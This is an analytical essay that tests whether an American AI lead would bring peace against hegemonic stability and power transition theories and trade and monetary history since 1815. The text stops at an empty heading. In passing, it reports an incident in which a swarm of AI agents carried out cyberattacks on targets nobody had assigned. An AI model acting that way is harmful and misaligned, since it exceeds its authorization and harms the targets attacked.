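# Would an American Lead in AI Stabilize the World? Hegemonic Stability and Power Transition Theories

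## The claim that an American AI lead keeps the world stable

Hegemonic stability theory and power transition theory are international relations theories about how the distribution of power among states affects war and order. Scholars developed them in the second half of the twentieth century, mainly by studying British power in the nineteenth century, the two world wars and American power after 1945. Since 2024, several AI executives, US officials and strategists have argued that if the United States stays ahead of China in artificial intelligence, the world will stay at peace and people will have time to decide how to live with the technology. They seldom cite the two theories, but scholars of war and order have spent decades testing claims of this kind.

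A *hegemon* is a state so much stronger than the others that it can set and enforce the main rules of international politics or trade. *Unipolarity* means that only one state is a first-rank great power, as the United States was in the 1990s, though that state may choose not to make or enforce rules. *Parity* is rough equality of power between two states, which researchers often define as the challenger having 80 to 120 percent of the leader's power. *Balancing* means building up arms or alliances to offset a stronger state. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. An *AI lead* is having more capable AI than any rival, whether by three months or ten years. An *AI monopoly* is an extreme lead, in which only one state has AI capable enough to be decisive.

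According to hegemonic stability theory, international order, especially open trade and sound finance, depends on one dominant state to provide it. According to power transition theory, major war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing rules catches up with the dominant state. Balance-of-power theorists expect other states to arm or ally against a state that gets too far ahead. Theorists of preventive war argue that a state that is falling behind may attack before its position worsens, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

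### What its advocates expect from a lead

The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian states. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and offer countries that took its side a share in the benefits of powerful AI as a carrot. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes the central passage, in which the last adversaries find it better to "give up competing with democracies" than to fight "a superior foe". Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the US program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He wrote that he saw no strong reason to think AI would inherently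 favor democracy or peace, so the outcome in his plan depends on who is ahead. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without a peer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a harder-line case four months earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and wanted the US government to take charge of building what came after it. He argued that a healthy lead would give the builders some margin for safety work and let Washington impose safety rules on everyone else. He also cited a nuclear precedent, the bargain, backed by American military power, in which other states agreed not to build nuclear weapons and received help with civilian reactors.

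Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, Washington tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese labs from "distilling" American models (training their own systems on the outputs). American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, compared with the "at least several months" that Anthropic reported in May 2026. Anthropic calls such a lead "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and expects it to attract allies, give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, and provide leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the other future, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and Anthropic calls the resulting race destabilizing. The harms it lists are mostly hasty releases, governments afraid to regulate, Chinese access to critical networks, and lost markets. *2028* offers little explanation of how near-parity would lead to war, which power transition theory addresses.

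Four months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a different use for the lead, which was to let companies slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in one incident a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had assigned. He thought an extra year or two, if companies spent it on making AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the danger and would give the public time to deliberate. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) reports that, under Amodei's proposal, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei also wanted to widen that lead. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his forecast that restrictions on China would widen it significantly "over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he expects AI to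 matter most geopolitically. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again paired coordination with China on safety with continued export controls.

US government statements are blunter and promise less. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's official web page gives the reason that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits. Asia Times quotes the plan's comparison with the space race, which the United States won. These passages promise rule-setting, which is what a hegemon does, but they do not mention peace.

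Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closer to arguing that an American lead is stabilizing. In June 2026, in remarks republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), he said that the Chinese were willing to talk about AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". Most of what officials say, though, is about the danger of coming second. In a clip from Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum speaks of an "AI arms race" that the country cannot lose. ChinaTechNews's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports Bessent's remark in September that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away. A Chinese lead may well be terrible, but it does not follow that an American lead would be peaceful, and arguments for the first claim are often used in place of arguments for the second.

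Officials and Amodei also disagree about what to do with the lead. Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, the Associated Press reported in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). At the end of September he announced a voluntary accord with six large technology companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although his White House had just taken steps toward a hotline with Beijing for AI incidents.

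### Three steps that can fail separately

Underneath these versions lies one chain of reasoning:

1. A lead in AI becomes a lead in national power.
2. A lead in national power produces peace and order.
3. That order leaves later choices open.

If each step had a 70 percent chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 34 percent chance. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why agreeing with each step on its own supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

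Aschenbrenner argues that a short lead in AI could become a large military advantage. He estimates that the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which won the ground war in 100 hours, was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. If AI compresses ten years of research into one, a two-year lead is worth twenty years of technology. Anthropic similarly argues that advanced models will speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. But it also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and security services. Bauschard makes a similar point about drones, which need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as software, and asks "lead in what?" The United States could have the best model while China has more robots in its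 factories, and no single ranking would show which country was stronger.

Advocates of an American lead offer the least argument for their claim that power will bring peace. Deterrence works only if the rival sees the gap and decides not to challenge the leader. Amodei's 2024 bargain also requires the rival to trust that the benefits will continue after it has stopped competing and has nothing left to bargain with. Corr, who endorses the plan, thinks it could work if democracies secure a monopoly over the most powerful AI. A monopoly is much harder to achieve than a lead of 12 to 24 months, and evidence that a monopoly would bring peace would give little reason to think that a lead would too, if a rival expects to close it by 2030.

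Even if an American lead brought peace, it could limit people's later choices. In 2025 Amodei raised the possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", as quoted in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO predicts a bipolar world*. A durable advantage appeals to the side that has it, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lead only gives people time to decide, because they might later want to undo that advantage.

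Amodei's essay of September 2026 makes a case for the lead that does not depend on national power or peace. A country 12 months ahead can devote 12 months to safety without falling behind, but doing so uses up the lead. If American companies hold back for the full 12 months and Chinese companies keep going, the two sides end up level, and there is no lead left to deter anyone. The lead would shrink somewhat more slowly than this, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models, and a slower leader would slow them too. Still, the months that Anthropic wants for deterrence are largely the same months that Amodei wants for caution. If the same parity extended to national power, it would be the condition that power transition theorists consider most dangerous.

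### Which options stay open, and whose

Options are open when people can still make or reverse important choices about AI and world order later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) lists chip export controls among the policies that "preserve optionality". This reasoning holds for Washington, which can sell a withheld chip next year but cannot take back one it has sold. But a Chinese lab that wanted the chip for a training run this year has lost that choice, even if the policy later changes. The claim that a lead keeps options open is therefore incomplete unless its proponents specify which options, for whom, and how hard the choices would be to reverse.

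In one version of Anthropic's first scenario, an American company finishes a model in 2028 that can find and exploit weaknesses in almost any software, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, the US government can use the model to repair its own networks, share it with allies, break into Chinese systems, offer access as part of a treaty, or leave it unused. If it waits a month, it can still do most of these things. The Chinese government has fewer options. It can accept whatever terms are on offer without knowing what the model has already done inside its networks, refuse and remain vulnerable, or try to disrupt the American program. By the time China catches up, others will have written rules that it then has to deal with.

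An advocate of the lead could accept all of this, because the lead is partly meant to close off some of Beijing's choices, such as coercing Taiwan. In his 2024 proposal, Amodei openly says that adversaries should end up abandoning the competition. But then the stability of the arrangement depends on how Beijing reacts to the loss, and Chinese officials are already describing it as one. The Associated Press reports that a senior Chinese security official wrote an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

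Third countries could also lose options. Anthropic recommends "locking in" American AI infrastructure abroad so that Chinese companies cannot gain a foothold. A government that has built its tax office and hospitals on American systems could switch suppliers later, but it would have to pay to rebuild those systems, and the cost would rise each year. Some choices, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), cannot be reversed at all, because nobody can recall the copies other people have.

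There is also the question of who within the United States decides how to use the lead. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would make room for it. Under an accord that leaves companies to police themselves, a handful of executives and the president initially control the time that a lead provides. They might use it for public deliberation, but being ahead of China doesn't oblige them to.

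### The first objections

Critics dispute the claim on several grounds. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, because a country that races to AGI before anyone knows how to control it may be unable to use what it wins. Nathan Robinson, in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, points out that authoritarian rule concerns how a state treats its own people, and asks what evidence shows that China threatens other countries. Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the outlook Aschenbrenner named "AGI realism", arguing that treating AI as a national security race helps create the hostile world Aschenbrenner thought he was describing. It remains unclear how much of the rivalry would exist without such talk. Bauschard asks what Beijing would do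 if it saw an overwhelming American advantage approaching, since it could see the lead that Washington considers a safety margin as a reason to act before it is too late.

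## How a dominant state is supposed to create order

Hegemonic stability theory is the best-known account of how one state's power creates international order. It began as an explanation of why the Great Depression of the 1930s was so deep and long.

### A buyer and a lender in a crisis

Charles Kindleberger, an American economist who had helped plan US aid to Europe after the Second World War, explained how a leading country creates economic order in his 1973 history of the Depression. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, credits that book with founding hegemonic stability theory and lists three things Kindleberger thought such a country must do. It must keep its market fairly open to imports, including goods that producers cannot sell elsewhere. It must lend abroad for the long term, and lend more when the world economy weakens. In a panic, it must supply short-term money to those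 who have run out.

Governments in a slump usually want to do the reverse. Farmers and manufacturers demand protection from cheap imports, investors bring their money home, and banks hold on to cash. Each country that gives in helps itself a little and hurts its trading partners, which then do the same. If one large economy keeps buying and lending, its partners can keep earning and repaying their debts, and the spiral slows. Britain had done this before 1914. By 1929, Kindleberger argued, Britain was no longer able to do it and the United States was not yet willing. For the world economy to be stable, he wrote, "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". The political scientist Robert Gilpin (1987) reports in *The Political Economy of International Relations* that Kindleberger later added two more duties, managing exchange rates and coordinating monetary policies.

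Kindleberger treated this stability as an international public good, a benefit that states enjoy whether or not they contribute to it. One country's use of a stable currency, for example, does not reduce what is available to others. Each government therefore has a reason to free ride, leaving others to contribute. Kindleberger expected the leader to carry more than its share, and he preferred the words "leadership" and "responsibility" to "hegemony".

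Nothing on Kindleberger's list concerns war. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) likewise describes the theory as a claim about economic openness and stability. Gilpin mentions international security as a possible public good, but a "more debatable" one, since a navy that makes one country safer can make its neighbor less safe. The expectation that an American lead in AI would keep the peace therefore goes beyond what Kindleberger claimed.

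### Why a large economy wants open trade

Kindleberger's duties are expensive, and he said little about why a government would take them on. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that governments act out of self-interest. He assumed that they want national income, economic growth, social stability and political power, and asked how open trade affects each of these in countries of different sizes and levels of development.

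Open trade raises income everywhere, and proportionally more in small countries, which cannot make everything efficiently at home. But it also disturbs social stability, because workers have to change jobs when world prices change. A large, developed economy is disrupted less, since trade is a smaller part of it and its skilled workers change jobs more easily. The country that would lose less from a break in trade has leverage over the other. Suppose two countries would each lose $5 billion a year if they stopped trading. That is 0.5 percent of a $1 trillion economy but 10 percent of a $50 billion economy, so only the larger country can convincingly threaten to close its market.

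An open trading system helps a large, advanced state grow while it stays ahead technologically, but it also sends capital and knowledge to future competitors. Krasner therefore expected open trade mainly while the dominant state was still rising. A dominant state that is losing its technological lead has less reason to keep the system open, even if it still has the largest economy.

He rated the chance of open trade under six distributions of economic power:

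| Development of the states | All small | All large | One much larger than the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | High |
| Unequal | Moderate | Low | Moderate to high |

In Krasner's version of the theory, a dominant state gives the best odds of open trade, but open trade can also arise without one. He rated it as equally likely in a world of small, equally developed states and in a world with one dominant state and unequal development. He questioned, however, whether the small states could agree on a trustworthy international currency.

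Krasner also expected states to respond differently to a dominant state depending on their size. He expected small states to join an open trading system because they gain a great deal from it and would have little political power anyway. Medium-sized states are harder to predict, and much depends on how the dominant state treats them. It can open its own market to them, withhold grants, or undersell them in other countries. Krasner thought force was a poor tool for changing economic policies and did not expect a dominant state to use it on states of this size. He acknowledged that the historical record only partly supports his argument.

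### Rules, revenue and rising costs

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, extended the argument from trade to how international politics is governed. He argued that no government stands above states, but the strongest states still have some control over the rest through their power, their prestige and the rules they set. He used "prestige" to mean a reputation for power, especially military power. A state whose strength others recognize can usually get its way without fighting. Gilpin thought the more peaceful periods of history were those in which everyone understood the ranking of states and nobody challenged it.

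This is the closest these theorists come to saying that dominance brings peace, and it depends on what other governments believe. States earn prestige mainly by winning wars, according to Gilpin, and nobody can measure military strength exactly before a war tests it. Reputations also lag behind actual strength, so a rising state may already be stronger than its reputation suggests, and will then demand changes that the older power sees no need to grant. A large lead that rivals cannot see or do not believe in would therefore do little to settle who has to give way.

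In Gilpin's account, a hegemon provides security and protects property rights "in exchange for revenue". Empires collected this revenue as taxes, but it now comes mostly through markets. Britain and the United States gained from trade, foreign investment and issuing the currency that others used, and their policies also benefited other states that were able and willing to take part. In his 1987 book, Gilpin added that a hegemon also gains influence, because it can open its market to friends and cut off trade, finance or technology to others, although he thought people greatly exaggerated how well sanctions work.

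He set two further conditions for an open economic order. The dominant state has to believe in open markets, and the other major powers have to want them too, because a hegemon can encourage strong states to follow its rules but cannot compel them. He found this combination only twice, under Britain in the nineteenth century and under the United States after 1945. The Soviet Union dominated its own bloc but built a restrictive economic order there, so a leader's power is a poor guide to the kind of order it will build.

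Gilpin argued that this arrangement eventually undermines itself. In his account, a society divides its income among protection, consumption and investment. Suppose a dominant state with an income of 100 spends 5 on protection and 75 on consumption, leaving 20 to invest. If protection rises to 8 and consumption to 80, only 12 is left, so the economy grows more slowly and the next increase is harder to afford. Gilpin expected spending on protection to rise because the best weapons become more expensive and rivals acquire the leader's military technology. He expected consumption to rise because citizens of a rich country expect more from private and public spending. Meanwhile, the open markets that the leader maintains help spread industry and know-how to its competitors.

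Gilpin knew of evidence against part of this. He noted that military spending took a smaller share of national income than it once had, partly because modern weapons were more effective. He presented the whole scheme as a plausible account of history, not as a set of tested hypotheses. Like Krasner, he also thought American power was already in decline, but Cohen concludes that both exaggerated the decline.

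### One payer or several

Kindleberger's "one stabilizer" must be large enough to benefit from keeping order even if it pays the whole cost. Suppose that keeping the sea lanes safe costs 100 a year and is worth 300 to the world, and that each state's benefit matches its share of the world economy. A state with 40 percent gains 120, so it will pay the full 100 and still come out 20 ahead, while everyone else gets 180 for nothing. A state with 25 percent gains 75, so it would lose 25 by paying alone. If no state is larger than that and each acts alone, nobody pays, and the world misses out on a net gain of 200.

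The threshold here is a one-third share. A leader that slips from 40 percent to 30 percent gains only 90 and stops paying, although the sea lanes are worth as much as before. Writers in the 1970s and 1980s worried so much about American decline because, on this logic, a moderate loss of relative size could end the whole service.

The conclusion holds only if states cannot act together. Suppose two states with 25 percent each would receive 75 each from the service. If they split the cost of 100 equally, each pays 50 and is 25 better off. Neither can profit by backing out, because the other would not pay the full 100 alone and both would lose the service. A treaty that takes effect only once both have signed would be enough to secure their cooperation.

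Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, centered his criticism on the theory's unstated assumption that collective action is impossible, which he argued is probably false. If states can act collectively, having one dominant state provide order is only a special case of cooperation. Cohen notes that Robert Keohane, the political scientist who named the theory, had made a similar point, and that the economist Thomas Schelling used the term "k-group" for a core of states small enough for each to make its contribution depend on the others'. Hausken and Plümper, in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, later used a game-theoretic model to analyze this kind of joint leadership.

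Snidal went further and argued that a hegemon's decline could leave the world better off. Suppose, in the same example, that a second round of patrols would cost another 100 and add 200 in benefits. The 40 percent state would gain only 80 from it and refuses, so the world gets one round. Now suppose the leader shrinks to 30 percent and a partner grows from 20 to 30. Together they would gain 120 from the second round, so they split the cost of both rounds equally. The world's net gain rises from 200 to 300, and the former leader clears 50 a year, compared with 20 when it was dominant. The partner used to get 60 without paying and now clears 50, so it might well try to keep free riding.

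Cooperation also gets harder as more states are involved. If a third state of 25 percent joins the earlier pair, any two of the three can afford the bill, so each would prefer to leave it to the other two. They have to agree on who pays and then monitor one another. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought that Snidal had defended his conclusion badly, but they reached a similar one with a different model. The claim that states can share leadership seems secure, but whether they would manage it in a particular crisis is much less certain.

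Snidal's other objection was that many international benefits are not public goods. A country can shut others out of its market, just as it can withhold advanced chips or AI models. Because it can charge for access or refuse it, it can prevent free riding, but it can also threaten other states with exclusion.

### Generous and coercive leaders

The same order can rest on two different arrangements, which Snidal called "benevolent" and "coercive". *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* describes the benevolent version as one in which a state with far more resources than the rest provides public goods for all of them. In the coercive version, the leader makes the other states pay.

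Under a generous leader, a weak state with 10 percent of the world economy receives a benefit of 30 and pays nothing. A coercive leader that charges the other states the full 100, in proportion to their size, takes about 17 from it. The weak state still gains 13, so it has reason to tolerate the arrangement. If the leader demands 200 from the other states, the weak state pays about 33 for a benefit of 30 and would be better off with no patrols. The leader then collects twice what the patrols cost and nets 220. Trade might flow just as freely in all three cases, so observers cannot tell from open sea lanes alone whether a leader is generous.

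The two versions also define a hegemon differently. A generous leader needs a large enough stake in the order to pay for it willingly. A coercive leader needs enough strength to make others pay, and could do so with a stake of only 25 percent. Under a generous leader, the danger for weak states is that it will tire of paying, so they should want it to stay rich. Under a coercive leader, the danger is that nothing will limit what it charges, so they may welcome its decline.

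Kindleberger leaned toward the generous version. Gilpin later recalled, in an interview that Cohen quotes, that Kindleberger thought the United States pursued cosmopolitan goals, whereas Gilpin and Krasner shifted the argument to the national interest. Real leaders mix the two, as Amodei's 2024 carrot-and-stick proposal would.

### A leader that binds itself

A weak state that accepts the leader's terms today still has to worry about what those terms will be in ten years, when it may depend on the leader even more. G. John Ikenberry (2000) built his theory around that fear. In *After Victory*, he studied what the winners of great wars did with their sudden surplus of power. A winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to build an order that they will accept. To build such an order, it has to convince them that it will not dominate or abandon them.

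In Ikenberry's account, the leading state makes a trade with the others. It gives up some of what it could take now and accepts rules and joint institutions that restrain it. In return, the other states commit themselves to an order that suits the leader and may outlast its advantage. Ikenberry writes that such orders "limit the returns to power", and he compares a strong one to a constitution, which limits what a party can do with an election victory. The losing party accepts the result because it has not lost everything and can win later.

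Of all the versions of the theory, this comes closest to the claim that a lead keeps options open. It does so only under certain conditions:

- **Self-restraint.** The leader has to pass up gains that it could actually take, and accept rules that sometimes go against it.
- **A voice for others.** Weaker states need ways to see how the leader makes its decisions and to influence them before they are final. Ikenberry thinks that the openness of American politics gave US allies this after 1945.
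- **Credible limits.** The leader must find it hard to drop its promises when they become inconvenient. Institutions help if they are costly to leave, and Ikenberry argues that democracies can bind themselves more firmly than other states. In 1815, he writes, a proposed general security guarantee failed mainly because the states involved could not make binding commitments, and the personal, eccentric foreign policy of the Russian tsar was the plainest example.

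Ikenberry argues that a large gap in power helps create order because the leader can give up short-term gains and other states badly want protection from it. The gap could also hinder this, since a state that hardly needs its partners has less reason to accept limits. In a later essay, Ikenberry counted the rise of unipolarity among the changes altering support for the American order.

The leader uses the bargain to "lock in" a favorable arrangement before its advantage shrinks. Member states can argue over policy inside the institutions, but they will find it hard to leave or to replace the basic rules. Ikenberry acknowledges that after 1945 Washington tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as it could. He asks why weaker states signed when they might reasonably have waited for better terms, and explains it partly by their fear of domination and abandonment.

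Most of his evidence concerns relations among allies. The order that fits his theory best joined the United States to other industrial democracies and left out the Soviet Union. He argues that Western institutions also reassured Soviet leaders at the end of the Cold War, which helps explain why they accepted a united Germany inside NATO, the American-led military alliance. This is a striking example of reassuring a rival, but the Soviet Union was in deep economic trouble and might have accepted this anyway. The other settlements he studies followed wars that had destroyed the old rules and left the losers too weak to insist on their own. An American lead in AI would come with existing institutions still in place and China undefeated.

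## How well hegemonic stability theory fits the record since 1815

Krasner tested his version of the theory against the history of trade in the same 1976 article that set it out. He expected trade to open while a dominant economy was rising and to close as it declined. He judged openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much countries traded within regional blocs. He judged dominance by comparing the leading economy with its nearest rival on income per person, total size, share of world trade and share of foreign investment.

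| Period | Leading economy | What happened to trade | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opened | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, starting to decline | Closed modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Opened | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States, dominant | Closed sharply | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, at its peak | Opened | Yes |
| 1960 to mid-1970s | United States, declining | Opened further | No |

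The theory fits only three of the six periods, a poor result that Krasner acknowledged. He called the pattern "out of phase". Britain kept its market open long after its position had weakened, while the United States began to lead decades after it had become the largest economy and continued to do so as its advantage shrank.

Krasner attributed the delays to domestic politics. When Britain abolished its tariffs on imported grain in 1846, it strengthened the exporters and bankers who profited from open trade, and in time it ruined the farmers who would have lobbied against it. In the United States, a century of tariffs had built up industries that wanted protection, and congressional committees settled disputes among them by raising tariffs for all of them. Krasner thought it took a catastrophe, such as a famine, a depression or a world war, to change such policies. This is plausible, but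 if policy can trail power by thirty years, the theory is of little use for predicting what a government will do in the next five.

One of the three successes is also weaker than it looks, because countries began to restrict trade when British dominance was at its height. By Krasner's own figures, Britain's share of world trade in 1880 was 2.2 times that of the next country, the highest that ratio ever reached. Austria-Hungary had already raised its tariffs in 1876, Italy in 1878 and Germany in 1879.

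### What Britain supplied before 1914

Britain did much of what Kindleberger later asked of a leader. It started cutting tariffs in the 1820s, before any other country, and when cheap grain from the American Midwest reached Europe, it let its farms decline instead of shutting the grain out. London banks financed other countries' trade, and foreign central banks kept reserves in London.

It is more doubtful that Britain made other countries trade freely. The political scientist Timothy McKeown argued in 1983 that British governments made few serious attempts to change other European countries' tariffs, which moved more with business conditions. Some of Krasner's evidence supports this view. The Anglo-French trade treaty of 1860 set off a series of tariff cuts across Europe, but Napoleon III signed it mainly to secure good relations with Britain. The United States, whose economy was larger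 than Britain's by 1860, stayed protectionist throughout the century. Britain forced weaker partners in India and parts of Africa and Latin America to open their trade, but it lacked the power to do the same to Germany or the United States.

The gold standard looks at first like a stronger case for British leadership. Governments promised to exchange their currencies for a fixed weight of gold, which kept exchange rates steady for decades. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, accepts that London was the center of this system. By one estimate, traders settled 60 percent of world trade in sterling. When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, money flowed in from abroad. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that the bank could almost have claimed to conduct "the international orchestra".

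But Britain did not recruit other countries to the gold standard. It officially adopted the standard in 1821 and remained almost alone on it for half a century. Other countries joined in the 1870s because new silver discoveries were driving down the price of silver, which threatened inflation wherever silver backed the money. The price in London fell 15 percent between 1871 and 1881. Britain's example and the hope of borrowing in London made gold more attractive, but each country adapted the system to suit itself.

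Britain also could not rescue the system alone. Eichengreen notes that in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907, the Bank of England was more likely to need a loan than to make one, and that the money would have come from Paris. In 1890, when the London bank Barings nearly failed, the Bank of England borrowed gold from France and Russia. He concludes that the gold standard depended on central banks sharing the goal of protecting their gold reserves, even when that meant fewer jobs at home.

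The stability also did not extend beyond the rich countries. When London raised its interest rate, Paris and Berlin raised theirs, and money drained out of Latin America and other poorer regions, which then struggled to keep their promises to pay in gold.

### A country that could lead and did not

By 1928 the US economy was more than three times the size of the next largest, but its lead in trade and foreign investment was smaller. Its share of world trade was 26 percent larger than Britain's, and its share of foreign investment was 55 percent larger. In the late nineteenth century, Britain's shares of both had been about twice those of its nearest rival. Krasner therefore left unresolved whether the United States could have kept the world economy open by itself, but it made little effort to do so. Congress raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, and the second increase led many other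 countries to raise trade barriers.

The United States was as unhelpful in finance. Through the 1920s, American investors lent to Germany, Germany paid reparations to France and Britain, and France and Britain repaid their war debts to the United States. The US government refused to treat the debts and the reparations as connected. When American lending shrank at the end of the decade, this cycle of payments broke down. There were exceptions, including President Hoover's one-year moratorium on these payments in 1931, but serious American leadership on trade began only in 1934, when a law let the president negotiate tariff cuts.

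Kindleberger drew his theory from this episode, and Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, restates it as the need for a leader that is both willing and able. A country's size is evidence only that it is able. The willingness condition also makes the theory too easy to defend, because order under a dominant state can be attributed to its power and disorder to its unwillingness to lead. To avoid this circular reasoning, a forecaster has to find out in advance who within the leading country gains from leading and who can block it, as Krasner tried to do for Congress.

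One other explanation of how the Depression spread is that countries competed for gold. Between 1928 and 1932, France's share of the world's monetary gold rose from 13 to 28 percent, and by the end of 1932 France and the United States together held nearly 63 percent. Other central banks raised interest rates to attract gold or keep what they had. Because they all did this, the increases largely failed to shift gold between them, but they made credit more expensive and pushed prices down everywhere. Economic historians have found that countries that left the gold standard early generally recovered sooner, which suggests that the standard itself spread the slump between countries.

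Eichengreen also doubts that one generous lender would have been enough. Britain raised $650 million in New York and Paris in the summer of 1931 to defend the pound, but had to leave the gold standard that September. A larger loan might have worked if investors had merely panicked, but if the pound was overvalued or the British budget unsustainable, more lending would only have delayed the departure from gold.

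None of this rules out Kindleberger's explanation. Eichengreen himself regards the interwar years as the best evidence for it, because a single dominant central bank might have stopped the scramble for gold. But an agreement between Washington, Paris and London might have stopped it too, so the 1930s are good evidence that coordination was necessary but much weaker evidence that a single state had to provide it.

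### Cooperation after American dominance shrank

After 1945 the United States did lead, and the system it designed at the Bretton Woods conference of 1944 tied other currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold. But it had to bargain even with Britain, which was nearly bankrupt and dependent on American money, and which won the right to change its exchange rate and restrict capital movements. To secure cooperation, the United States also gave Europe $11.6 billion under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952 and accepted European and Japanese barriers against its own goods.

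Eichengreen's 1987 paper includes a small model of why a dominant country tends to pay others instead of punishing them. In an example with invented numbers, two countries have fixed exchange rates. Either can take 6 units of output from the other by devaluing, but each devaluation also disrupts trade, which reduces their combined output by 10. The two countries share that loss in proportion to their size.

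In a simple two-country example, each devaluation takes 6 from the other country and costs the two economies a further 10 in total, split by size. If the countries are equal in size, the first to devalue gains 6 and loses 5. The other then devalues too, because that wins back 6 at a cost of 5. Both end up 10 worse off, and because each can foresee this, neither starts. If one country has 80 percent of the joint economy, the small one gains 6 from devaluing and loses only 2. Retaliation would win back 6 for the large country but cost it 8, so it holds back. It would rather pay the small country 5 not to devalue, because an unanswered devaluation would cost it 14. Once its share falls below 60 percent, retaliation becomes worthwhile. On this reasoning, a leader should become less tolerant of devaluation as its share of the economy shrinks.

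The dollar system had a flaw that American success made worse. Other countries needed more dollars as trade grew, but each new dollar abroad was another claim on the same stock of American gold. In 1949 that stock was worth six times what foreign governments held in dollars, but from 1965 it was worth less than their holdings. For a while, governments shared the burden of supporting the dollar. In 1967 and 1968 a group of them, including the United States, sold $3 billion of gold to hold its price down, and $2.2 billion of that gold was American. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a temporary 10 percent surcharge on imports, and by 1973 the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed.

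By then the American share of world trade, which had been more than twice that of any other country in 1958, was only 18 percent larger than West Germany's. Under Krasner's theory, trade should have become less open. Governments did impose new restrictions, but they also completed major rounds of trade negotiations in 1979 and 1994, the second of which created the World Trade Organization. The trade system kept growing even though another part of the American order had collapsed.

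Robert Keohane offered the best-known explanation in *After Hegemony* (1984). He agreed that American dominance had helped to create the postwar institutions, but argued that states could keep them running without it because they found them useful. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year while both keep tariffs low. If one cheats, it gains 5 a year until the other notices and retaliates, after which each gains 1. Over five years, each country gains 15 if neither cheats. A cheater gains only 9 if its partner notices after one year, but 17 if its partner takes three years to notice. An institution that collects trade statistics and hears complaints can therefore sustain cooperation by exposing cheating sooner, even if it punishes no one itself. Setting up such a body is expensive, so states have reason to keep an imperfect one they already have.

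Keohane did not claim that institutions always sustain cooperation after a hegemon declines. One of his cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 to share supplies in an emergency. It did little to stop the scramble for oil in 1979 but did somewhat better in 1980. His argument is mostly about rich allies that have many dealings with one another, and it gives less reason to expect cooperation between rivals.

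Another group of scholars replied that there was nothing to explain, since American dominance had never ended. Bruce Russett wrote in 1985 of a "vanishing hegemony", and Susan Strange called lost hegemony a "persistent myth" two years later. They argued that the share of world trade was the wrong measure. The United States still issued the world's main currency, protected most of the other rich countries and was home to many of the largest companies. *Trump, American hegemony and the future of the liberal international order* (Stokes, 2018) makes a later version of this case, calling the United States a "structurally advantaged" hegemon, meaning that the benefits of its position outweigh the burdens of leadership, without any need to coerce others. The financial crisis of 2008 supports this view. When banks around the world ran short of dollars, the Federal Reserve lent foreign central banks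 more than $500 billion, which no other institution could have done.

If Russett and Strange were right, the United States was still the hegemon after 1971, so those years do not show that cooperation can outlive a hegemon. But their reply leaves the theory without an agreed measure of dominance, so a supporter can always find some measure on which the leader is still ahead.

### Statistical tests

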